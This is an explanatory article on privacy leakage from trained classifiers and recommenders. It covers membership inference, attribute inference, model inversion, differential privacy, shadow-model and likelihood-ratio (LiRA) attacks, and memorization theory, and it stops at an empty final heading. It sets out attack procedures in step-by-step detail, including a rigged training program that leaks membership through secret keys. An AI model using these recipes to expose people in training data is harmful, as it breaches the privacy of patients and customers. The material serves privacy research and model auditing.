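# Privacy leakage from classifiers and recommender systems, and what it predicts for language models

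## Why were models that only give a label or a ranking thought to be safe?

In machine learning, privacy leakage is the disclosure of facts about particular people through a model trained on their records. Unlike in a data breach, nobody steals the records. An outsider who has only the model, or only permission to query it, infers the facts from its answers. From about 2008, researchers demonstrated such leaks from published statistics, and then from systems with narrow tasks, such as suggesting a drug dose, recognizing a face or listing books that sell together. Language models later raised the same concern, but predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications of AI, according to the US standards agency, NIST (2025).

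### What the model does and what an outsider sees

A discriminative model maps an input to a label, a score or a ranking, and does not generate new text or images. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on the records of 10,000 past patients. Each record contains the patient's age, sex, symptoms, test results and the doctors' diagnosis, and the classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from the other fields.

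During training, a program takes each record, computes the model's prediction, and calculates a loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.61. After many passes over the same 10,000 patients, the loss on those patients is low.

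A model's error rate is usually higher on new patients than on the patients it was trained on. This difference in performance is called the generalization gap, and a model with a wide gap is "overfitted". In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) give a real case similar to the imaginary hospital. They used a Google service to train a classifier on 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict which of 100 common procedures a patient had undergone. It was right for 66.8% of the patients in its training data and 51.7% of other patients, a gap of 15 points.

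Such models output little. A classifier may return only a label, but it often also returns a confidence vector, a list of probabilities, one per class, that add up to one. For the Texas classifier, that means 100 numbers per patient. Recommender systems return a ranking instead. A shop keeps a table of customers and purchases, calculates which items tend to share buyers, and publishes a list of related items beside each product. Some sites published much more. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) noted that LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing one's books, gave the exact number of users who owned both books in a pair, and that the recommendation site Hunch let any user fetch its whole table of item-to-item covariances.

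Black-box access to a model only lets an outsider send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them read the model itself, including its parameters. Cloud services in the 2010s sold both. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) examined BigML, a marketplace where a model's owner chose which kind of access to sell. BigML's white-box decision trees included a count of how many training records had followed each branch.

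### Four things an attacker might want

Suppose that an insurer can query the hospital's classifier, and that one of the people it insures is a woman called Maria.

In membership inference, the insurer already has Maria's full record and wants to know whether the hospital trained the model on it. If the hospital trained the model only on patients from its HIV clinic, confirming that Maria's record was included would reveal that she has HIV.

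In attribute inference, the insurer knows part of Maria's record, such as her age, symptoms and diagnosis, and tries to infer whether she carries a certain gene variant. It runs the classifier once with the variant and once without, then checks which output better fits her known diagnosis, allowing for how common the variant is.

In model inversion, the attacker picks a class, such as "tuberculosis", and adjusts an artificial patient one feature at a time until the classifier's confidence in that class is as high as possible. The result is the model's representation of a typical tuberculosis patient, which need not match any real person. But when each class is a single person, as in face recognition, a typical member of the class looks like that person.

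Training-data reconstruction is the most ambitious of these attacks because the attacker tries to recover Maria's actual record from the training set without already having it.

Researchers use these names inconsistently, especially "model inversion", which got both of its meanings from one research group. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, introduced the term for guessing a patient's genetic markers, which is attribute inference. A year later, Fredrikson and colleagues extended it to producing a recognizable face from a name and access to a face recognition system. NIST uses the term for class representatives, Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, include both meanings, and *SoK: Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it as another name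 for data reconstruction. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, list a dozen or so such conflicts and object to calling attribute inference "model inversion". From here on, the term has only the second of Fredrikson's meanings, building an input that represents a class.

### How to score an attack, and how to bound one

The true-positive rate of a membership attack, which some papers call recall, is the share of real members that it flags. An attack that flags 500 of 1,000 members has a true-positive rate of 50%.

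The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack flags by mistake. Even a low rate can produce many false positives, because non-members usually outnumber members. In an extreme example, Levi and Dagan prove that a good enough membership test can become a reconstruction attack, which lists every candidate record, tests each one, and keeps those the test flags. Their proof lets the attacker design the distribution that the data come from, which no real attacker can do. Even with that advantage, 10,000 training records lead to a list of more than 100 million candidates, and the false-positive rate has to be below one in 100 million for the output to contain no non-members.

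Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members, and it depends on how common members are among the candidates. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, an attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 500 members and 10 non-members, for a precision of 98%. With 100,000 non-members instead, the same attack flags 1,000 non-members, and its precision falls to 33%. Shokri and colleagues tested on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would give a precision of 50%, which is the baseline for their figures.

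Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a training procedure produces. If two datasets differ only in Maria's record, the procedure satisfies the definition when, for every possible result, the probability of getting it from one dataset is at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other. This only makes sense if the procedure involves chance, so in practice the developer adds random noise.

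The number ε (epsilon) sets how tight the limit is. At ε = 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by about 11%, and an insurer who studies the model learns almost nothing about whether Maria was in the data. At ε = 1 they can differ by a factor of 2.7, and at ε = 5 by a factor of 148. According to NIST, the US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which allows a factor of more than 300 million. These are upper limits, though, and actual leakage may be far lower.

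### Four reasons to feel safe

The belief that releasing only a label or a ranking protects people appears mainly in the opening pages of papers that set out to refute it and in the habits of institutions. It combines four claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

One claim is that the output is too small to carry personal information. A diagnosis is one term out of a hundred, and a list of related books names no readers. Calandrino and colleagues described this view in 2011, and set out to refute it, writing that outputs which reveal only relationships between items "may suggest that they pose no meaningful privacy risk". Fredrikson and colleagues likewise granted that recovering a face "would seem impossible" if the service returned only a name. Their attack relied on more than the name, using the confidence values that face recognition services commonly returned with it.

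The claim is based on a single answer, but an outsider can ask for thousands. A choice among 100 labels carries at most 6.6 bits of information, so a thousand answers can carry 6,600. Most of that will concern medicine in general, but there is enough capacity for some of it to be about individual patients. Returning only the label also helps less than one would hope. When Shokri and colleagues attacked a neural network they had trained on the Texas data, they told members from non-members correctly 83% of the time with the full confidence vector and 73% with only the label. The label was still useful because the network made different mistakes on patients in its training data than on other patients.

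A second claim is that combining many people's data hides each individual. Calandrino and colleagues state this one too, noting that because recommendations draw on thousands to millions of users, one might assume that nobody can trace them back to a single customer. They managed to do so by watching how the lists changed over time. People's actions are better evidence that this claim was believed. Fredrikson and colleagues observed that medical researchers often shared patient datasets only with other researchers but published the dosing models they had fitted to those same patients, as with the blood thinner warfarin. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, described a "conventional understanding" in European law that a trained model is not personal data because it no longer contains unique records. Firms that could not freely trade data were selling or renting out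 models instead. The safety of models was mostly an unstated assumption, and some of the people publishing dosing formulas may never have considered the question.

The claim had already failed for plain statistics by 2003. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, describes an attack that Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved works. Each person in a dataset has one secret bit, such as whether they have diabetes. For every possible group of people, a curator publishes the number of diabetics in the group as a fraction of the whole dataset, with an error of up to α. The attacker searches for any assignment of bits that agrees with all the published figures to within α. The true figure for the group of people without diabetes is zero, so the published figure is at most α, and the attacker's assignment can wrongly label at most 2α of the dataset as diabetic.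 By the same reasoning, it can wrongly label at most 2α as not diabetic. The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 4α of the people, which is 4% if α is one percentage point.

Publishing a figure for every group is unrealistic, but later attacks needed only about as many figures as there are people, provided that the figures were more accurate. Dwork and colleagues point out that the coefficients of a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, count as statistics of the relevant kind. A single regression with twenty coefficients and 10,000 patients still gives the attacker far too few equations to solve for everyone's secret, so the result does not show that an ordinary classifier exposes its patients. It does show that aggregation alone doesn't guarantee privacy, which depends on how many figures are released and how exact they are.

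The third claim, that a model that predicts well on new people has not stored the people it was trained on, has the strongest argument behind it. If a classifier behaves exactly the same on new patients as on its training patients, a membership attack has nothing to detect. Shokri and colleagues wrote that "ideal" well-regularized models, meaning those trained with techniques that limit overfitting, "should not leak much information about their training data". One of their results is consistent with this. A model that predicted income from census records was 84.8% accurate on its training data and 84.2% accurate on other people, and the attack on it did no better than chance.

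Another of their results fits the claim less well. On shopping records, a model from Google's service had a gap of 34 points, while two from Amazon's had gaps of 47 and 50. The Google model should have leaked least, but it leaked most, with a median attack precision of 94%, against 74% and 84% for the Amazon models. The gap is also an average over everybody, so it can be small even when a few unusual people stand out sharply. The claim is best read as a useful tendency that doesn't guarantee any particular person's privacy.

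The last reason was another mostly unstated assumption, that whatever leaks is harmless. Hardly anyone defends this in general terms. Fredrikson and colleagues remarked that the counts on BigML's decision trees "may seem innocuous". The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* reports a blunter version from people who were unimpressed by attacks on US census tables because the demographic data did not seem very sensitive. They were talking about published statistics, but the same objection could easily be made about models.

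Revealing that a record was in a model's training data is sometimes harmless. If an attacker learns that a certain photograph of a truck helped to train a vehicle recognizer, no one is worse off. Revealing that a person's medical data were used can be harmful, and research funders evidently took this view early. In 2008 a team led by Nils Homer showed that someone who had a person's DNA could use a study's published gene frequencies to tell whether that person had taken part. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust changed the rules on access to such statistics in the studies they fund.

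### Confidentiality is not control

A different argument, easily confused with this one, holds that narrow AI is safer than general AI because it cannot act broadly. A model that reads chest X-rays cannot browse the web, write code or pursue a plan. NIST, by contrast, describes systems in which developers connect language models to private databases and give them tools for taking actions, such as a browser or a command line.

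That argument concerns control, meaning whether people can limit what a system does, and it may well be right. But limiting a system's actions does not ensure confidentiality, because outsiders may still learn from the system about the people in its data. An X-ray classifier with no tools or plans can be easy to control and still report a few points more confidence for patients whose scans it was trained on, which can reveal that their scans were in the training data.

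## How can an outsider tell whether a record was used to train a classifier?

Suppose the insurer sends Maria's X-ray to a hospital's classifier, which reports pneumonia with 97% confidence. The insurer can't tell from that figure alone whether her scan was in the training data, because the scan may just be easy to read. It needs to know what confidence the classifier would have reported if the hospital had trained it without her scan. Nobody outside the hospital can observe that, so an attacker has to estimate it. Much of the progress in membership inference since 2008 has come from better estimates.

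### Finding one person in a pooled study

The idea began in genetics. Studies that look for the genetic causes of a disease examine hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. In 2008 many of these studies kept participants' genomes private and released only averages, such as the share of patients' gene copies that had an A at a given position. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, described a "base assumption" among geneticists and forensic scientists that such pooled figures could not identify anyone. They mainly wanted to find out whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture taken from a surface many people had touched, but the same calculation works on a study's averages.

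The attacker needs the person's DNA profile, the study's averages, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. Everyone has two copies of most positions, so one person's own frequency for the letter A is 0, 0.5 or 1. At each position the attacker computes

D = |person − reference| − |person − study|

which is positive when the person is closer to the study than to the reference population. The attacker then averages D over all positions and divides by its standard error. For someone who did not take part, the result should be near zero. A large positive result means that the study's averages lean towards this person's DNA more than chance can explain.

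A single position gives almost no evidence of whether someone took part. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, suppose that at each position 30% of the population's gene copies have an A. One participant shifts each of the study's averages towards their own value by about 0.0003, while chance differences in who else took part shift it by about 0.01 in either direction. But the participant's shifts all add to D in the same direction, and the chance shifts mostly cancel out. Over 50,000 independent positions, D adds up to about 15 for a participant, with a random error of about 2.3.

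Homer and colleagues tested the method on DNA they mixed in the laboratory. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, it detected every contributor with no false positives, even when each person had supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In two-person mixtures, the only false positives were relatives of the contributors. A parent's profile was enough to detect a son or daughter, so an attacker does not need the participant's own DNA.

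The test's weak point is its reference population. If the reference group's ancestry differs from the participants', anyone who shares the participants' ancestry will look closer to the study group than to the reference group, whether or not they took part. Homer and colleagues could choose a well-matched reference group because they had made the mixtures themselves, but an outsider may have to guess. The US National Institutes of Health removed pooled results of this kind from public view and required researchers to apply for access, without waiting to learn how often outsiders would guess well.

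### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues used shadow models, which are classifiers that the attacker trains to imitate the target. Shadow models replace the reference population, because a classifier does not publish averages that an attacker could compare with one. The attacker chooses the shadow models' training data, so they know which records each model was trained on and can study how its answers on those records differ from its answers on others.

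Their main experiment used 197,324 shopping records, each listing which of 600 products a shopper had bought. They grouped the shoppers into 100 buying styles and used Google's service to train a target classifier on 10,000 of the records. The classifier predicted a shopper's style from their purchases.

1. Train 20 shadow models with the same Google service, on shopping records that were not in the target's training data. The attacker does not have to know what kind of model the service builds.
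2. Query each shadow model with its own training records and label the resulting confidence vectors "in". Query it with an equal number of other records and label those vectors "out".
3. Sort the labeled vectors by the true buying style of the shopper. For each of the 100 styles, train a small neural network, called an attack model, to tell "in" from "out". Separate attack models help because a classifier's usual confidence varies from class to class.
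4. Query the target with the record in question and pass its confidence vector to the attack model for that record's style, which returns a probability of membership.

This attack produced the 94% for Google's service and the 74% for Amazon's with default settings, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are median precision over the 100 classes, although Shokri and colleagues call them median accuracy in their introduction. The attack also identified nearly all of the members of the training set.

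An attacker who can only query the target may have no shopping records to train shadow models on, so Shokri and colleagues generated synthetic ones. Their program started from a random record, changed up to 128 purchases at a time, and kept each change that did not lower the target's confidence in a chosen buying style. Once the target was confident enough, the record could join the shadow data. Each record took 156 queries on average. With shadow models trained on 30,000 of these records, the attack reached a precision of 90%, but it identified only 53% of members, compared with 99% when the shadow data were real. Its precision was below 10% for a few rare buying styles, because the target had seen too few such shoppers for the search to find records that it confidently assigned to those styles.

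The attack also worked with cruder substitute data. When the attacker knew only how popular each product was and invented shoppers by drawing each purchase independently, the attack caught 99% of members with 80% precision. In a test on location check-ins, replacing a tenth of the shadow data with random values lowered precision only from 68% to 67%.

The results on hospital records were weaker than their reputation. Shokri and colleagues report "over 70% accuracy" on the Texas data in their introduction, but precision exceeded 70% for only half of the 100 procedures and was 66% over all records. Precision exceeded 85% for more than 20 procedures, so some groups of patients were much more exposed than the overall figure suggests.

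The attack was much less precise when the classifier sorted the same shoppers into fewer styles. Precision was 93.5% with 100 styles, 86% with 50, 59% with 20, and 50.5% with two, which is barely better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues reason that a classifier has to retain more about its training data to separate many classes, and that a longer confidence vector gives the attacker more information. They may be right, but the experiment cannot isolate these effects, because the generalization gap also grew, from 1.5 points with two styles to 34 points with 100. Some of their highest figures came from classifiers that hardly anyone would deploy, such as a median precision of 97% against an image classifier that was right about only 20% of new images.

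### Flagging records with low loss

Training 20 models to attack one takes a lot of work. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) tried a much simpler rule in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. A record with a low loss is more likely to be a member, because training lowers the loss on members.

In the crudest version, the attacker flags a record as a member if the classifier labels it correctly. Against the Texas classifier, this rule would flag 66.8% of members and 51.7% of non-members, which are the classifier's accuracies on the two groups. Yeom and colleagues define an attacker's advantage as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Here it is 15.1 points, equal to the classifier's generalization gap.

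Their theorem extends this to any loss that cannot exceed some maximum B. The attacker looks up the loss on a record and calls the record a non-member with a probability of loss/B, so that a record with the maximum loss is always a "non-member" and a record with zero loss never is. On average, this attacker calls new records non-members at a rate of (average loss on new data)/B, and makes the same call about training records at a rate of (average loss on training data)/B. Subtracting one from the other gives

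advantage = generalization gap / B

where the gap is the difference in average loss. If a classifier overfits, then, somebody with almost no resources can gain some information about membership.

The theorem assumes that the training records and the new records are drawn independently from the same population, that the attacker is equally likely to get either kind, and that the attacker knows the record's true label. It also assumes that the loss has a maximum, but the logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers has none. The gap is an average over all the training sets that the developer might have drawn, so a particular model's gap may differ. For neural networks, Yeom and colleagues compared a record's loss with the model's average training loss, a figure that developers often publish. This attack needed one query per record and no shadow models. Against networks of the size that Shokri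 and colleagues had attacked, it identified the same share of members with only slightly lower precision.

A similar rule works on models that predict a number, such as a drug dose. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve and are twice as spread out for new patients as for patients in the training data, the best cut-off flags about 83% of members and 50% of non-members. The attacker can sometimes find the spread of the errors in the article that presents the model.

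The theorem gives the exact advantage of one simple attacker, but it doesn't limit what other attackers can achieve. On the shopping data, the Google classifier was right for 99.9% of members and 65.9% of non-members. An attacker who guessed that every correctly labeled record was a member would have a precision of 60%, while the shadow-model attack reached 93.5%.

Yeom and colleagues also proved that a classifier can leak without overfitting, by rigging a training program. For each real image, the program used secret keys to generate three images of random noise with arbitrary labels, and trained the classifier on those too. Anyone with the keys can regenerate the three noise images for a candidate photograph. If the classifier returns all three expected labels, the photograph was almost certainly in the training data. On handwritten digits, the larger rigged networks had a gap of under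 two points between training and test accuracy, yet someone with the keys still had an advantage of at least 90 points. The rigging reduced the classifier's accuracy by only 1.4 points. An honest developer would never do this, but the result shows that a small gap doesn't prove privacy. Honestly trained models can also leak without a large gap, because of how they memorize unusual examples.

The same paper does give a true upper limit for models trained with differential privacy, where no attacker's advantage can exceed e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 11 percentage points. At ε = 1 it is 172 points, which is uninformative because the advantage can never exceed 100.

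### Why a good average can hide a useless attack

In a test on shopping data with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack by Shokri and colleagues identified 99.4% of members with a precision of 93.5%, which implies that it also flagged about 7% of non-members. But only 10,000 of the 197,324 shoppers were in the target's training data. An attacker who tested every shopper at those rates would flag about 9,900 members and 12,900 non-members, so most of the shoppers flagged would be non-members.

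Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that the field was wrong to judge attacks by their average accuracy. They compared two imaginary attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people with certainty and the second is practically worthless.

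They then demonstrated this problem with the low-loss rule in a real test. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as trucks and birds, and used the other half as non-members. The classifier was 92% accurate on new images. Overall, the low-loss rule was right about membership 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the rule should be most reliable, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. An attacker could therefore use the rule to identify some non-members with confidence, but attackers rarely want to know which records were left out of the training data.

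Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the false-positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and reporting how many members (records used in training) the attack still identifies. An insurer that identifies twenty patients of an HIV clinic with near certainty does serious harm, even if it learns nothing about the thousands of others. Carlini and colleagues prefer the false-positive rate to precision because precision depends on the share of members among the candidates, which is often unknown. Other areas of computer security already report results at low false-positive rates.

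There is a case for also keeping the averages, since someone deciding whether to hand over their data might reasonably ask about the typical risk. Most people may face no detectable risk even when the true-positive rate is a few percent. But an average cannot show whether anyone is badly exposed, which is usually the concern when the records are sensitive.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The low-loss rule fails because it applies one cut-off to every record. Any competent classifier will be confident about a textbook case of pneumonia, whether or not it was trained on that scan. An unusual scan might get a confidence of 0.3 from a classifier that wasn't trained on it and 0.95 from one that was. The attacker should compare the target classifier's confidence with what is normal for that scan.

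Carlini and colleagues' attack, called LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), does this with shadow models. In most of their tests they trained 256 of them, each on a random half of the available data. Any given record was therefore in the training data of 128 models and absent from that of the other 128. For each model, the attacker notes the confidence p that it gives to the record's true class, and converts it into log-odds:

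score = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. The conversion matters because raw confidences pile up just below 1, while log-odds roughly follow a bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and spread. The attacker fits one curve to the 128 scores from models trained on the record and another to the 128 from models trained without it. To get the likelihood ratio, the attacker then queries the target, computes its score, and divides the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

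Here is an invented example. The target gives Maria's scan a confidence of 0.99, so the score is 4.6. Suppose that the scores of models trained on the scan have a mean of 5, that the scores of the other models have a mean of 2, and that both have a spread (standard deviation) of 1. The target's score is 0.4 from the first mean and 2.6 from the second, so the ratio is

e^(−0.4²/2) / e^(−2.6²/2) = e^(−0.08) / e^(−3.38) ≈ 27

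A score of 4.6 is about 27 times as likely if the scan was in the training data as if it was not. If the insurer's initial estimate of the probability that the scan was included was 50%, the probability is now 96%, but if the initial estimate was 1%, it is now only about 21%.

For an easier scan, models trained on it average 4.8 and the others average 4.5. The target's confidence is again 0.99, but the ratio is 0.98, so the insurer learns almost nothing. The low-loss rule would treat the two scans the same way.

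Carlini and colleagues chose the likelihood ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. It implies that if the two curves are correct, no other test based on the same score can catch more members at the same false-positive rate. But the curves are estimates, and the score is only one number from the model, so LiRA is not necessarily the best possible attack.

The table compares LiRA with the two older attacks, which Carlini and colleagues reran on the same classifiers. CIFAR-100 is a harder image collection with 100 classes.

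| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with one attack model per class | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The three attacks have similar average accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identifies 28 times as many members of the CIFAR-10 training set as the older shadow-model attack. At that rate, LiRA would correctly flag about 2,100 of the 25,000 members and wrongly flag 25 of 25,000 non-members. If there were a hundred times as many non-members, it would wrongly flag 2,500 of them, more than the number of members it correctly flagged. The attacker would then need a stricter setting. At a false-positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA still identified 2.2% of members, or about 550 images,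 and would wrongly flag about 25 non-members in the larger pool.

Most of the gain came from combining parts that others had already developed. In 2019, Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues published an attack with a separate cut-off for each record. When Carlini and colleagues reran it, it identified 1.7% of CIFAR-10 members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Adding both log-odds and bell curves raised this to 5.6%. The rest of the gain came from querying the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image as well, which helps because developers commonly train on such copies.

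LiRA takes a lot of compute. A CIFAR model takes six minutes to train, so 256 of them take about a day on one machine, but larger models take far longer. With fewer than 64 shadow models, the attack weakens quickly because the curves become unreliable. The attacker may also have to train new shadow models for each new batch of candidates, since half of the models must have them in their training data.

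Carlini and colleagues offer an "offline" version that avoids the retraining. It uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high for a non-member. In Maria's case, a non-member would score 4.6 or more about one time in 200. The offline version identified 7.1% of CIFAR-10 members at the 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 8.4% for the full attack.

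An attacker also needs data that resemble the target's training data. The attack worked equally well whether or not the attacker's images overlapped with the training images, when both came from the same source. It identified fewer members when the attacker's images came from a different source. A wrong guess about the target's design weakened the attack only slightly. Against one network that somebody else had trained, using shadow models of a different size lowered the share of members identified from 5% to 4%.

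Almost all of these tests used photographs of objects, which are not sensitive data. Carlini and colleagues did run LiRA on the shopping and hospital records, but put the results in an appendix because they considered those datasets too simple to support general conclusions. Their figures are good evidence that LiRA is stronger than earlier attacks, but much weaker evidence about how many patients a hospital's classifier would expose. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), which tests the attack in less favorable conditions, researchers still widely regard LiRA as the state of the art for black-box attacks at very low false-positive rates.

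### Fewer models, and a look inside

Later researchers tried to reduce the computation required. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) introduced RMIA, which can work with only a few shadow models, which it calls "reference models". A few models are enough to estimate a rough average confidence for Maria's scan, though not to draw the two bell curves that LiRA uses. RMIA divides the target's confidence in her scan by this average. It then calculates the same ratio for a large sample of other people's scans and counts how many of those ratios hers exceeds by a set margin. If the target is unusually confident about her scan, compared both with the reference models and with its behavior on other scans, her scan was probably in the training data. The other scans provide information that LiRA has to get by training more models, and running scans through an existing model takes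 very little computation.

All of these attacks need only black-box access. An employee, an auditor or anyone who downloads an open model can also read its parameters and its activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute. In *LeakBoost*, Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) used this access to probe image classifiers without shadow models. Their program records the activations that a candidate photograph produces, then starts from an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels over 80 to 200 steps until it produces similar activations. The program gives this new image, instead of the photograph, to an existing membership test called GLiR, which examines the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training on the image would make to the parameters.

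The artificial images made a large difference on some networks but not on others. With AlexNet, an older design, trained on CIFAR-10, GLiR caught 1.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when it examined the original photographs, barely more than the 1% that guessing would catch. With the artificial images it caught 20%. On a small vision transformer, a more recent type of network, the share rose from 0.9% to 11.8%. But on DenseNet it rose only from 1.2% to 2.2%, and on ResNet-18 it fell slightly and stayed at chance level.

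Kravchik Taub and colleagues suggest that the method amplifies differences in the gradient, which would explain why it did little for three membership tests that rely on other signals. Their suggestion does not explain why the method's effect depends so heavily on the type of network. The signal had also almost vanished after 200 steps on the vision transformer, so an attacker has to know when to stop.

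These results do not show that reading a model's internals works better than LiRA. Kravchik Taub and colleagues compared their method only with other white-box attacks, all of which did little better than chance on these networks. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, their best true-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 3%, below LiRA's 8.4%, though the two teams attacked different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Kravchik Taub's team also tuned the number of steps and other settings for each network on 2,000 images known to be in its training data. An outsider would not have such a list, but a company would, so for now the method looks more plausible as a way for companies to check their own models before release.

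## Why do classifiers memorize individual examples?

On average, a good classifier treats its training records roughly the same as new ones, but it can still memorize individual records. The reason is not obvious, since a classifier that has learned what pneumonia looks like should not need the details of Maria's scan.

### Networks can fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the ten classes, so two nearly identical frogs might be labeled "truck" and "ship". They trained a standard image network on these photographs, and it learned all 50,000 random labels. It classified 9.8% of new images correctly, which is what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on its training images,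 but it classified about 86% of new images correctly.

The result also held on ImageNet, a much larger collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A network learned 95.2% of the random labels, although Zhang's team had not adjusted any settings to help it. It still learned about 90% when the team used the usual techniques against overfitting.

No pattern connects the photographs to their random labels, so the network must have stored something about each photograph. The experiment shows that such networks have enough capacity to memorize an entire training set and that ordinary training can make them do it. It also rules out the explanation that they do well on new images because they are too simple to memorize the training images. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, if the available models were that simple, training on random labels would have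 left many errors on the training images.

The experiment does not show that networks memorize when the labels are true, because true labels give them a pattern to learn instead. Zhang's team came closer to that case by randomizing only some of the labels. The networks fitted every label, true and false, and still did better than chance on new images, so a network can evidently learn the pattern and memorize the exceptions at the same time. Even with fully random labels, networks do not only memorize. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels first sometimes helped a network when it later trained on fresh images, so it had learned something general about photographs.

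### A score for memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a definition that also works for true labels. The memorization score of example i is

mem(i) = P(correct label for i, if trained with i) − P(correct label for i, if trained without i)

The rest of the training data stays the same in both cases. The probabilities reflect randomness in training, such as in the parameters' starting values.

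Suppose a training set contains an ordinary photograph of a truck on a road and an unusual one of a truck lying upside down in a ditch. If 100 networks are trained on the full set, 99 label the ordinary photograph correctly. If 100 are trained without that photograph, 97 still label it correctly because they can learn from the other trucks. The photograph's score is therefore 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02. For the truck in the ditch, 95 of 100 networks are right if they trained on the photograph and only 10 of 100 if they did not, so its score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85.

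A score of 0.85 means that membership leaks. On this photograph, the crude attack that flags every record the network labels correctly has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 10%, so its advantage is 85 percentage points, the same as the score. LiRA can do better because it also uses the network's confidence. The score concerns only the label, so it does not mean that anyone could recover the photograph from the network.

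Feldman also proves that, on average over the training sets the developer might have drawn, the mean score in a training set equals the generalization gap in accuracy. If a classifier trained on 10,000 patients has a gap of one point, the scores add up to about 100. Every patient might have a score of 0.01, which would expose no one very much, or 100 patients might have scores near 1 and the other 9,900 scores near zero. A small gap therefore limits total label memorization, but it doesn't show whether that memorization is spread evenly or concentrated in a few patients.

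### The long-tail argument

Why would a training method that memorizes labels be any good? Feldman's answer has five premises.

1. Each class consists of many subgroups, a few of them common and most of them rare. "Bird" covers many species, which people photograph close up, in foliage or against the sky. The rare subgroups together make up a large share of the data, the "long tail".
2. Some subgroups therefore appear in the training set exactly once.
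3. A classifier cannot label a subgroup reliably until it has trained on a member of it. Fitting even one member makes it more accurate on the others.
4. A lone example may come from a subgroup that will turn up again, or from one so rare that it will never matter, or it may simply have the wrong label. Nobody can tell which from a single example.
5. The subgroups that will turn up again are common enough, taken together, that ignoring them would noticeably reduce accuracy.

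It follows that a training method with near-optimal accuracy has to fit the lone examples, including many that turn out to be useless. Feldman puts a price on refusing:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of lone examples the classifier gets wrong)

τ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in n training examples. Feldman considers a case where subgroup frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. If there are ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses on those examples gets 90% of them wrong. Guessing raises its error by about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or seven percentage points, when the lowest achievable error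 is about 15%.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed frequencies. The subgroups that matter have a frequency near 1/n, so each should appear about once in n examples. Feldman proves that if every subgroup is either much more common or far rarer than that, ignoring lone examples reduces accuracy by almost nothing, however many there are. More data also reduces the loss. In a version with 5,000 subgroups, capping every score at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 3.5 points with 10,000 examples, but by 1.5 points with 50,000.

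The theorem also depends on the third premise, that a classifier's answer on one example tends to carry over to the rest of its subgroup. A developer could build a classifier that violates this premise by making it give wrong answers on its own training photographs. It wouldn't lose any accuracy on new ones, because exactly the same photograph almost never comes up twice. (This would be a terrible privacy measure, because the deliberate errors would reveal which photographs were in the training data.) Feldman proves that the premise holds for some simple classifiers and gives reasons to expect it to hold for deep networks.

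### What happens when the memorized examples are removed

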